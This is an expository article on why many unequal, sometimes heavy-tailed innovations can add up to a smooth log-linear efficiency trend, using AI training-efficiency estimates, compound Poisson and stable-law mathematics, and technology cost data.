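# When many heavy-tailed innovations add up to a smooth aggregate trend

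## What is being added up when efficiency improves?

Efficiency is output or performance per unit of input, such as lumens per watt, kilometres per litre, or a chess program's playing strength per second of computing time. In many technologies it has risen for decades, often close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that it multiplies by roughly the same factor every year. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware performance about every two years, is a familiar example.

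Much recent work concerns the training of AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well on a body of data. Researchers measure the "compute" this takes as the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one team needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given score, and a year later another team needs 350, efficiency has risen by a factor of about 2.9.

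Any such line combines the effects of separate inventions. Most are small, such as a slightly better way to set the step size during training or to normalise the numbers passing through the network, but once in a long while somebody replaces the whole design. These inventions arrive at irregular intervals, and some improve efficiency by a few per cent while others improve it several-fold. Even so, the resulting curve often looks more like a ramp than a staircase. Whether that is surprising depends mostly on how unequal the improvements are.

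### From factors to sums

An innovation here is one identifiable change of method that raises efficiency. If three successive innovations multiply efficiency by 1.1, 1.5 and 3, together they multiply it by 1.1 × 1.5 × 3 = 4.95. The natural logarithms of the three factors are 0.095, 0.405 and 1.099, which add up to 1.60, the logarithm of 4.95. An innovation's log gain is the natural logarithm of its factor, so a doubling is a log gain of 0.69.

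Total efficiency at time *t* is then a running sum:

$$\ln E(t) = \ln E(0) + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{N(t)}$$

Here *E* is efficiency, *g* with a subscript is the log gain of one innovation, and *N(t)* is the number of innovations adopted by time *t*. A plot of efficiency on a logarithmic scale is a plot of this sum, so explaining a straight line on that plot means explaining why a sum of unequal numbers grows at a steady rate.

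Logarithms also allow a fair comparison of sizes. In the example, the threefold innovation supplies 69 per cent of the total log gain, and matching it would take between eleven and twelve 1.1-fold innovations. As a running example, suppose a field adopts 20 independent innovations a year with an average log gain of 0.05, or about 5 per cent each. The log gains add up to an average of 1.0 a year, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.7 a year and doubles every 8.3 months.

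The usual measure of one innovation in AI is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the innovation's effect. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) refines the definition by letting the gain vary with the size of the training run. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f* may be much larger for a big model than for a small one. The sum above treats each gain as a single number, which is reasonable only where *f* is nearly constant.

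### The curve for language models

The most cited efficiency curve in AI is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text, with scores on three standard test collections. The score is perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. For about 231 of the models they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*, and the compute for a training run is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. They then fitted an equation of this form:

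$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}\,e^{-p(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-q(Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), *Y* is the publication date, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The fractions express the known regularity that larger models and more data lower the loss with diminishing returns. The exponentials represent better methods, which each year make a model perform as if it had *e*^(*p*/*a*) times its actual parameters and *e*^(*q*/*b*) times its actual data. The product of these two factors is the yearly growth in "effective compute", so the total log gain per year is *p*/*a* + *q*/*b*.

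In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues fitted *p* = 0.004, *a* = 0.068, *q* = 0.036 and *b* = 0.040. The parameter term contributes 0.06 a year and the data term 0.90, for a total of 0.96. That implies a doubling about every 8.7 months, close to their median of 8.4. Neither *p* nor *q* alone differs reliably from zero, but their errors offset each other, so the combined rate is statistically solid.

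The equation has no term for individual inventions, and its trend is a straight line because it assumes one constant rate. Ho and colleagues looked for a one-time change of pace by letting the rate differ before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for the 2017 cutoff, and they call the test statistically under-powered. They also state that their method cannot give reliable information about short periods or particular innovations. The data support a weaker claim, that a constant rate describes the models decently, with an R² of about 0.91 on held-out cases. Versions of the equation that let the scaling exponents change over time do about as well.

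The main estimate is that the required compute halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The conference abstract gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. The preprint's 95 per cent interval was narrower, at 4.5 to 14.3 months, because it used one preferred equation, while the conference abstract's interval pools the results of many. In the conference version, the preferred equation alone gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and the pooled results give 7.5 months.

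Ho and colleagues used the pooled rate to calculate a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, a total log gain of 10 in nine years, and described the figure as a naive extrapolation. This is the number later writers repeat most, and they usually attach it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they doubted that anyone could now train a tiny model to match a huge one by applying every modern improvement at once.

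The models behind the line span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute, and even models from the same year can be far apart. In an appendix to the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate progress without the equation, using the compute that later models needed to match three well-known older ones. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. They set this approach aside, partly because the halving time varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

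### Revisions and rivals

The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage of building a model and, at the time, by far the largest. They leave out later stages such as fine-tuning and training models to reason at length.

Whitfill (2025) raised the sharpest objection to the method in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A developer's choice of how much compute to spend may depend on how good its methods are, which the dataset does not record. If the developers with the best methods in a given year also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the best methods go with small runs, the estimate is too high. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill's post summarising the note, reports a simulation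 in which the error reached a factor of four in either direction. Applying experimental results, which he calls speculative, he found weak evidence that the 2024 figure is overstated ninefold. If that applies to the log gain per year, 2.8-fold annual progress becomes about 1.1-fold.

Most other new estimates have gone the opposite way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one capability scale. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how capability rises with compute when methods stay fixed, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The estimated gain is 4-fold a year using LLaMA 2 but 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1, and they could not explain the difference.

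An even faster estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has already reached it. Using data on models from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training, it estimates that this compute falls between 16-fold per year (the median across capability levels) and 60-fold per year (a mean with subjective weights).

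Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gathers estimates of pre-training progress whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its writer, who also worked on the 2024 study, concedes that the study assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, which he calls "clearly false". He still thinks several-fold progress a year is likely, because different approaches keep producing that result, and he suspects that much of it comes from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, gives two more modest figures, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 3-fold from a study of falling prices among open models. Gundlach and colleagues, using experiments and extrapolation, could account for 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold.

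| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Log gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.5–64) | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, same period, itemised | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods for their date | 9 (3–40) | 2.2 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2.8–4.1 |
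| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10 (2–50) | 2.3 |

The estimates vary partly because the rows measure slightly different things. The running example, at 1.0 a year, is close to the 2024 estimate and below most of the newer ones. The slope is of limited use in explaining why the trend is smooth, because the same yearly log gain of 2 could come from forty innovations of 0.05 each or from a single innovation that multiplies efficiency by 7.4.

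### Thin tails and heavy tails

Those two possibilities differ in their distribution of sizes. The mean of a distribution is its ordinary average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how unequal the sizes are. The tail is the part that contains the rare, very large values.

Suppose two fields both follow the running example, with 20 innovations a year and a mean log gain of 0.05. In the first, sizes follow an exponential distribution, the standard benchmark for a thin tail. In the second, they follow a power law, where the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power minus α, with α set at 1.5. A chart of how often each size occurs would look broadly alike for the two fields, with many small gains near zero and fewer large ones. A gain above 0.25, which raises efficiency by at least 28 per cent, occurs about once in seven years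 in the first field and once in three in the second. A gain above 1.0, which is more than an average year's total progress, occurs about once in 24 million years in the first field and once in 23 years in the second.

A distribution like the second has a heavy tail: very large values are far more common than under an exponential distribution. The exponent α is the tail index, and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. Each doubling of size divides the chance of exceeding it by 2 to the power α, so by 8 when α is 3 but only by 2.8 when α is 1.5. Below 2 the variance stops being a fixed number. Anyone who computed the average squared size from more and more cases would see it settle for a while, then leap when a new giant arrived, and it would never converge. (Below 1 even the mean goes the same way.)

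This gives two limiting cases. In one, many innovations arrive each year and none is large compared with the yearly total. Their random variations mostly cancel, so the log of efficiency rises steadily. In the other, a few enormous innovations make up most of the sum. The curve stays nearly flat for long stretches and then jumps, so the average rate over any decade depends on whether that decade contains a jump.

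Real records can combine small fluctuations with sudden jumps. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, plotted the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers update it frequently, from 2013 to 2024. The curve drifts upward with small fluctuations, apart from one large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. To describe such a series, they used random processes that can include sudden jumps, in particular those based on stable distributions, in which a parameter, also written α, controls how heavy the tails are.

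## When do many separate gains make a steady trend?

Suppose innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each brings a random log gain *X*. An arrival is equally likely in every short interval of the same length, regardless of what came before, and the gains all follow one distribution, whatever the date. Statisticians call the running total of these gains a compound Poisson process, where "Poisson" refers to the arrivals and "compound" to the sizes of the gains.

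This is roughly the simplest random version of the sum of log gains. It leaves out budgets, fashions, and breakthroughs that make other breakthroughs easier. In the running example λ is 20 a year, so the average gap between innovations is 18 days. In about two years out of three, the number of innovations falls between 16 and 24.

### The slope and the wobble

Write *S(t)* for the total log gain after *t* years. The expected number of innovations is λ*t*, and each adds E[*X*] on average (E[ ] denotes an average), so

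$$E[S(t)] = \lambda t\,E[X]$$

The slope of the trend is therefore λE[*X*], the arrival rate times the average size.

The actual total strays from this average for two reasons: the sizes vary, and so does their number. The proof in Random's *Compound Poisson Processes*, a chapter of an online probability text, takes them one at a time. Fix the number of gains at *n*. Since the gains are independent, their variances add up to *n* Var(*X*), which averages λ*t* Var(*X*) once *n* is free to vary again. The count itself has variance λ*t*, because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and each extra arrival moves the total by E[*X*]. That contributes λ*t* E[*X*]². Adding the two gives

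$$\mathrm{Var}[S(t)] = \lambda t\,\left(\mathrm{Var}(X) + E[X]^2\right) = \lambda t\,E[X^2]$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. Dividing it by the expected total gives the relative wobble:

$$\text{relative wobble} = \frac{\sqrt{E[X^2]}}{E[X]\,\sqrt{\lambda t}}$$

The ratio √E[*X*²] / E[*X*] measures how unequal the gains are. It is 1 when all gains are the same size, 1.41 when they follow an exponential distribution, and higher for more unequal distributions. The other factor, √(λ*t*), is the square root of the expected number of innovations. A hundred times as many innovations cut the total's relative fluctuations to a tenth.

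### The running example in numbers

If the 20 innovations a year have exponentially distributed log gains with an average of 0.05, then E[*X*²] is twice the square of the average, or 0.005, and the variance of the total log gain grows by 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year. The total log gain over one year averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Efficiency grows by a factor of 2.0 in a year one standard deviation below average and 3.7 in a year one standard deviation above. The yearly total falls below 0.5 about one year in 25 and rises above 1.5 about one year in 15.

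Over ten years, the gains total 10 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard deviation falls from 32 per cent of the total to 10 per cent.

Over a single month it is 110 per cent, and nearly one month in five contains no innovation. A monthly chart of this field therefore shows irregular steps, while a chart of the decade shows a steady rise.

The largest single gain in the decade is surprisingly modest. Imagine the 200 sizes as 200 light bulbs that all start burning together, each with an average life of 0.05. The first failure comes after 0.05/200 on average, the next after a further 0.05/199, and so on, until the last surviving bulb burns for another 0.05. The expected maximum is the sum of these gaps:

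$$0.05 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{200}\right) \approx 0.05 \times 5.88 \approx 0.29$$

That is a 1.3-fold improvement, about 3 per cent of the decade's progress. Deleting the decade's best invention from the record would hardly change the chart.

If every gain is instead exactly 0.05, the largest gain shrinks almost sixfold, but the wobble falls only from 0.32 to 0.22 over one year and from 1.0 to 0.71 over ten. Half of the variance in the exponential case came from the unequal sizes. The other half came from the changing number of arrivals, which remains when the sizes are equal. Twenty exponential gains a year therefore fluctuate exactly as much as ten equal gains with the same expected total. Moderate inequality halves this field's effective number of innovations but leaves enough for a steady trend.

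### Two theorems behind the smoothing

The law of large numbers is the theorem that an average of many independent draws settles on the true average. Here the relevant quantity is *S(t)*/*t*, the average progress per year, whose variance is λE[*X*²]/*t* and falls towards zero as the record lengthens. An inequality due to Chebyshev turns this into a guarantee. The chance that the average pace misses its long-run value by more than ε is at most

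$$\frac{\lambda E[X^2]}{t\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a ten-year record of the running example, the bound on the chance of a miss of 0.3 or more is 11 per cent, while the true chance is about 0.3 per cent. The bound is crude because it has to hold for every distribution with the same variance.

The sharper figure comes from the central limit theorem, under which the total approaches a bell-shaped normal distribution whatever the shape of the individual gains, provided their variance is finite. The formula for the compound Poisson process shows how this happens, at least when the tail of *X* is thin enough for the expansion below to exist. The logarithm of the average of *e*^(*sS*), a function that encodes the whole distribution of *S*, is

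$$\lambda t\left(E[e^{sX}] - 1\right) = \lambda t\left(s\,E[X] + \tfrac{s^2}{2}E[X^2] + \tfrac{s^3}{6}E[X^3] + \dots\right)$$

Subtract the mean from *S* and measure the remainder in standard deviations, which amounts to setting *s* = *u*/√(λ*t* E[*X*²]). The expression becomes

$$\frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{E[X^3]}{6\,E[X^2]^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\lambda t}}\,u^3 + \dots$$

For a normal distribution, *u*²/2 is the only term. The later terms depend on the shape of the distribution of gains, and they shrink as the number of innovations grows. The *u*³ term measures skewness, or lopsidedness. In the running example, skewness falls from 0.47 after one year to 0.15 after ten. At 0.47, very good years are more common than equally bad ones.

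The standard deviation of the total log gain keeps growing, but it shrinks relative to the total. For the decade, one standard deviation either side of 10 runs from an 8,100-fold improvement to a 60,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues also calculated a total log gain of 10 for language models over nine years, so two fields with that underlying pace could easily end up sevenfold apart.

### Why the record looks straighter than it is

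A sum of innovations remembers its accidents. If a field has a poor year, it starts the next one from a lower level, and nothing pulls it back to the old line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast two ways of writing Moore's law that differ on exactly this point. In both, *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost and μ is its average yearly change:

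$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t \qquad\qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

On the left, the cost follows a fixed line, and the shock *e* affects one year only. On the right, each year starts from the previous year's actual level, so every shock *n* stays in the total and the cost has no fixed line to return to. The model on the right is a random walk with drift, and so is the compound Poisson process when observed once a year.

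People still draw a straight line through such a curve. If the line joins the first and last points of ten years of the running example, the gap between line and curve at the halfway mark is half the difference between the two five-year totals. Each total has a variance of 0.5, so their difference has a variance of 1.0 and half the difference has a variance of 0.25. The typical deviation in the middle is therefore 0.5, on a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 10, and it is smaller everywhere else.

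The uncertainty about where the decade would end was 1.0, twice as large, but measuring against the ruler doesn't show it because the ruler passes through the end point wherever that is. A lucky decade that totals 12 and an unlucky one that totals 8 look equally straight but have different slopes.

The usual measure of straightness is R², the share of a series' variation that a fitted line accounts for. For a random walk with drift, most of that variation is the climb. In the running example, the climb contributes a variance of about 8.3 over the decade, and the deviations from the best-fitting line average about 0.07, so R² is about 0.99. If two innovations a year, ten times as large on average, replace the 20, the standard deviation of the ten-year total rises to 3.2, a factor of more than 20 in efficiency either way, but R² is still about 0.93. Few people who saw that R² on a chart would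 guess that the next decade might bring half as much progress, or one and a half times as much.

A series with no trend can look as if it has one. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks without drift and found an R² of about 0.44 regardless of the length of the series. The residuals (deviations from the line) showed only about 14 per cent as much variation as the original series, and the conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. Efficiency records do have a real upward drift, so the main danger for them is false precision. If an analyst fits a line to eleven yearly points of the running example and treats the residuals as independent noise, the standard error of the slope comes out near 0.03, but the actual uncertainty is about 0.1.

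*Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that when a trend line is fitted to a random walk, the residuals have a spurious cycle with a main period of 0.83 times the length of the sample. In a ten-year record, that is a slow wave of roughly eight years, which a reader could mistake for a slowdown followed by a recovery even though the underlying pace never changed.

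Economists have had the same problem with pairs of series. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, retells a deliberately absurd case in which accumulated sunspots accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in national income. He also cites a warning sign that Granger and Newbold found in their simulations, a high R² together with a low Durbin–Watson statistic. That statistic compares each residual with the one before it, and is near 2 when residuals are independent and falls towards 0 when they drift slowly above and below the line. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, proved that standard F tests do not adequately separate a true trend from a random walk and that the Durbin–Watson statistic is a valuable check.

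This statistic needs enough data to be informative. For the running example, it would be about 0.1 with ten years of monthly observations, which is a clear warning. With yearly observations it would be about 1.2, which is too close to 2 to be conclusive with only eleven points.

### How real technologies compare

Farmer and Lafond applied the random walk to yearly cost data for 66 technologies. Cost per unit is the inverse of output per dollar, so a falling cost means rising efficiency when money is the input. They discarded 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant. For the remaining 53, they forecast later costs from each possible past year. They estimated the drift as the total change divided by the number of years, so the estimate depended only on the first and last observations in the window.

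Forecasts made with this method go wrong because of future shocks and an error in the estimated slope. With *m* years of past data and a horizon of τ years, the squared error grows roughly as τ + τ²/*m*. Extending ten years of the running example by another ten gives a forecast gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is a factor of four either way. Farmer and Lafond tested this pattern on more than 6,000 forecasts, and it closely matched how the errors grew with the horizon.

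Their results also allow a rough estimate of the effective number of innovations in a real trend. If gains were independent and equal in size, dividing drift by wobble and squaring the result would give the number of gains per year. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in log terms with a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives about four. The cost of DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell by 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.38, which gives between one and two. Solar module costs fell by 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives fewer than one every two years.

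These numbers are not literal counts, because cost series also move with material prices, demand and measurement error, which add variation and lower the implied number of gains. Still, the running example behaves by this measure as if it had ten equal gains a year, which makes it considerably smoother than the real technologies on the list.

Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more from year to year. Across the improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which the yearly standard deviation equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, with an R² of 0.87. They knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that it might reflect a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement might amplify fluctuations.

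Under the compound Poisson formulas, the wobble would grow with the square root of the slope if fast technologies had more innovations of the same size, and in proportion to the slope if they had the same number of larger innovations. The straight-line fit is close to proportional, but Farmer and Lafond's alternative fit on logarithmic scales has an exponent of 0.72, between 0.5 for the square root and 1 for proportional growth. Larger innovations therefore probably explain much, but not all, of the difference between fast and slow technologies.

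*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), which simulates inventions as combinations of existing ideas, supports the same view. It takes as established that the noise around a trend is proportional to the trend's slope. It attributes differences in the pace of improvement at least partly to how a technology's components interact and how its design scales, rather than to research spending.

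### What has to hold

The smoothing depends on many innovations, finite variance in their sizes, independence, and a stable arrival rate and average size. The table changes one feature of the running example at a time. Totals are for ten years, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Change | Slope per year | Ten-year total | Relative wobble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 ± 1.0 | 10% |
| All gains equal | 1.0 | 10 ± 0.7 | 7% |
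| A tenth as many gains, each ten times as large | 1.0 | 10 ± 3.2 | 32% |
| Twice as many gains | 2.0 | 20 ± 1.4 | 7% |
| Each gain twice as large | 2.0 | 20 ± 2.0 | 10% |
| Gains arrive in groups of five | 1.0 | 10 ± 1.7 | 17% |

Having more innovations of the same size makes the trend steeper and reduces its fluctuations relative to its slope, while larger innovations also make it steeper but leave the relative fluctuations unchanged.

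The wobble formula needs a finite variance because it includes E[*X*²], which is infinite for a power law with α below 2. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors. That is mildly reassuring for yearly cost data, but their series often have only 15 or 20 points and could easily miss rare, very large gains.

Independence looks doubtful, because Farmer and Lafond could match the errors they observed only by letting shocks in neighbouring years be positively correlated. This means that good years tend to follow good ones. Without the correlation, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the observed ones. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because averaging prices over a year can create it.

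*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides other evidence, from 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including 385 AI tasks, protein structures and Formula 1 lap times. If records were independent, the variance of their number could not exceed the mean. In all nine domains, however, the variance grew approximately as the square of the mean, a sign that records cluster. If an average of 20 records had a variance near 400, the typical deviation would be about as large as the average itself, and the count would not become much steadier relative to its average over a longer period. The data include only how often somebody beat the best result so far, not the size of the improvement, so they bear on the arrivals in the model but don't settle how much total efficiency fluctuates.

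Yin and Wang found that records accumulated more slowly than in proportion to the number of attempts, so a steady arrival rate of records requires a growing number of attempts per year. The slope at any date is the current arrival rate times the current average size of an innovation. If innovations become twice as frequent and half as large, the slope stays at 1.0 and the curve gets smoother. If only one of the two changes, the line bends, but readers may not notice for a long time. In the running example, distinguishing a doubling of the arrival rate from the wobble at two standard deviations would take little more than a year of data on either side of the change. An increase of a fifth would take about twenty years on either side.

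## What changes when a few gains are very large?

The formula for the relative wobble fails when the tail index α is below 2, but the trend may still be steady. That depends on how fast the largest single gain grows as innovations accumulate.

Suppose the chance that a log gain exceeds *x* is *m*/*x* to the power α, where *m* is the smallest possible gain. This is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. Among *n* gains, one on average exceeds the size at which this chance equals 1/*n*. Solving for that size gives

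$$x = m\,n^{1/\alpha}$$

The typical largest gain therefore grows as *n* to the power 1/α. If α is 3, the number of innovations has to rise eightfold to double the typical largest gain. It has to rise 2.8-fold if α is 1.5, and by 41 per cent if α is 0.5.

The total grows in proportion to *n* if the gains have a mean, and the ordinary fluctuations around it grow as √*n* if the gains also have a finite variance. The largest gain grows as *n*^(1/α). When α is above 2, the largest gain grows more slowly than the ordinary fluctuations, and the central limit theorem applies. When α is between 1 and 2, the largest gain grows faster than √*n* but more slowly than *n*. The total still has a trend with a constant slope, but its deviations from the trend are about as big as the largest gain. When α is below 1, the largest gain grows faster than *n*, and the total has no fixed slope.

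For α between 1 and 2, dividing the size of the deviations by the size of the total gives

$$\text{relative wobble} \propto \frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The standard deviation is infinite here, so "wobble" has to mean a typical distance, such as half the width of the range that holds 80 per cent of outcomes.

| Tail index α | Relative wobble shrinks as | Growth in *n* that cuts it tenfold |
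|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | *n*^(−0.50) | 100 times |
| 1.8 | *n*^(−0.44) | 180 times |
| 1.5 | *n*^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | *n*^(−0.17) | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.1 | *n*^(−0.09) | 100 billion times |

If a field has an α of 1.5 and produces a steady 20 innovations a year, its record would have to cover 10,000 years to be ten times smoother, relative to its total, than its ten-year record. With an α of 1.2, it would have to cover ten million years. The law of large numbers still holds in both cases, but it works too slowly for anyone to see this much smoothing in a lifetime.

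### Stable laws

A distribution is called stable if the sum of *n* independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, after a shift and a stretch. The stretch factor is always *n* to the power 1/α, for some α greater than 0 and at most 2. The normal distribution is the case α = 2. Every other stable distribution has a power-law tail with index α and is specified by α, a location, a scale and a measure of asymmetry. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used this family in their work on the chess program Stockfish.

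Stable laws matter because sums converge to them. The generalised central limit theorem drops the condition of finite variance, and any limit is then a stable law. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, states the version due to the mathematician Paul Lévy. Take *n* independent draws with a power-law tail of index below 2, subtract a centring constant from their sum, and divide by

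$$a_n = \text{the size that one draw in } n \text{ exceeds}$$

The result converges to a stable law with the same index. The divisor *a*ₙ is the typical size of the largest draw, calculated above, so the sum fluctuates on the same scale as its largest term.

Log gains of successful innovations are positive, so their rare large values all lie on one side, and the limiting stable law is skewed as far as possible in that direction. When α is between 1 and 2, the chance that the total falls below its average is 1/α, which is two in three when α is 1.5 and five in six when α is 1.2. Most records of such a field therefore understate its long-run pace, while a few overstate it by a lot.

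When a sum of heavy-tailed gains is very large, one gain usually accounts for nearly all of it. Arata (2020), in *The Role of Granularity in the Variance and Tail Probability*, considers two Pareto draws whose sum exceeds a large value *x*. As *x* grows, the chance that both draws are fairly large falls much faster than the chance that a single draw exceeds *x*. For large *x*, the probability that the sum exceeds *x* is therefore close to the probability that the larger draw does. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) makes this result precise for any number of draws and any α between 0 and 2.

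When gains are thin-tailed, as in a field where they follow an exponential distribution, an unusually good decade contains somewhat more innovations than average. These innovations are also somewhat larger than average, but none is large enough to stand out.

### The running example with a heavy tail

A Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 has a mean of three times its smallest value, so setting the smallest gain to 0.0167 keeps the average at 0.05. With 20 innovations a year, the slope is still 1.0. The yardstick *a*ₙ for a ten-year record of 200 gains is 0.0167 × 200^(2/3), or 0.57.

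| Ten-year record | Exponential sizes | Pareto sizes, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 10 | 10 |
| Median total | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Middle 80 per cent of totals | 8.7 to 11.3 | 7.6 to 12.2 |
| Median largest gain | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Largest gain in the luckiest tenth of decades | above 0.38 | above 2.6 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 20 | below 1 in 10¹⁵ | a little over 1 per cent |

All 200 draws in a decade stay below *x* with probability exp(−200 × (0.0167/*x*)^1.5). Setting this to 0.5 gives a median largest gain of 0.73, which doubles efficiency in one step. That gain makes up about 8 per cent of a typical decade's progress, so removing it would leave a visible notch in the chart without changing its overall shape. The average largest gain is about 1.5, twice the median, because one decade in ten contains an innovation that multiplies efficiency by 13 or more.

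Over the middle 80 per cent of outcomes, the heavy-tailed field is less than twice as variable as the thin-tailed one, so someone who had seen a handful of decades from each might not tell them apart. The difference is clearer in the last row. A decade's total practically never reaches twice its expected value with exponential sizes, while with Pareto sizes it does so about once in seventy or eighty decades, nearly always because of one very large gain.

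Attempts to measure the variance of gains in the same field also fail. If a gain has tail index α, its square has tail index α/2, which here is 0.75. When the index is below 1, a sum depends on a few terms, however many are added. *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series* (2023) gives limits from which one can calculate how unevenly the terms contribute. In the running example, the squared gains are on average as concentrated as if their whole sum came from four equal innovations. A variance estimate therefore mostly reflects the sizes of a few gains, whether the sample contains 200 or 20,000.

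### Gains without a mean

When α is below 1, the average gain is infinite and the typical total grows as *n* to the power 1/α, which is faster than *n*.

The stable law with α = 0.5, known as the Lévy distribution, allows an exact calculation. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) gives the size that a sum of *N* such draws stays below with probability *p*:

$$Q = \frac{c}{2}\,N^2\left[\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-p)\right]^{-2}$$

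Here *c* sets the scale and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function related to the normal curve. Every percentile grows as *N*², so doubling the number of innovations quadruples the median total log gain. The average gain is therefore typically larger in a longer record than in a shorter one. The 90th percentile is 171 times the 10th percentile for any *N*, so the relative spread never narrows.

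In such a field, the average pace of progress since the beginning usually rises without limit, because every so often one gain exceeds all the earlier gains combined. Across many such fields, the median curve of log efficiency grows as the square of time. The completed record of a single field need not bend upward, because all orderings of the same gains are equally likely and the largest gain falls in the first half as often as in the second. Either way, the curve consists of a few large jumps separated by flat stretches, so a straight line with noise describes it poorly.

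How much of the total does the largest gain supply? The answer follows from the power law in a few steps. Measure sizes in units of *a*ₙ. For large *n*, the expected number of gains above any size *x* is then *x*^(−α), so gains near size *x* have a density of α*x*^(−α−1). Let *M* be the largest gain. The gains below it contribute on average

$$\int_0^M x\cdot\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,M^{1-\alpha}$$

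Dividing by *M* and adding 1 for the largest gain itself gives the ratio of the total *S* to *M*. The quantity *M*^(−α) varies from record to record, with an average of 1, so

$$E\left[\frac{S}{M}\right] = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

*Levy defects in fluctuating pattern of liquids* (2008), which uses the result in a theory of how liquids turn to glass, derives the same limit in a different way. The total is on average twice the largest gain when α = 0.5 and five times the largest when α = 0.8. Neither ratio depends on the number of innovations in the record.

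A second measure is the sum of the squares of each gain's share of the total. It equals 1 if one gain supplies the whole total and 1/*n* if *n* gains contribute equally. It is also the chance that two units of progress, picked at random from the total, came from the same innovation. *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series* gives its expected value for long records of independent draws as 1 − α, which is 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 0.2 for α = 0.8.

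Physicists call this sum the participation ratio and use it to detect "condensation", the concentration of a finite fraction of a total in one member. *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass* (2017) notes that condensation happens without any special mechanism when independent draws have an infinite mean. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) proves that the largest term's contribution falls steadily as α rises. When α is above 1, the largest term's share of the total tends to zero as the record lengthens, though at α = 1.2 this is noticeable only in a very long record.

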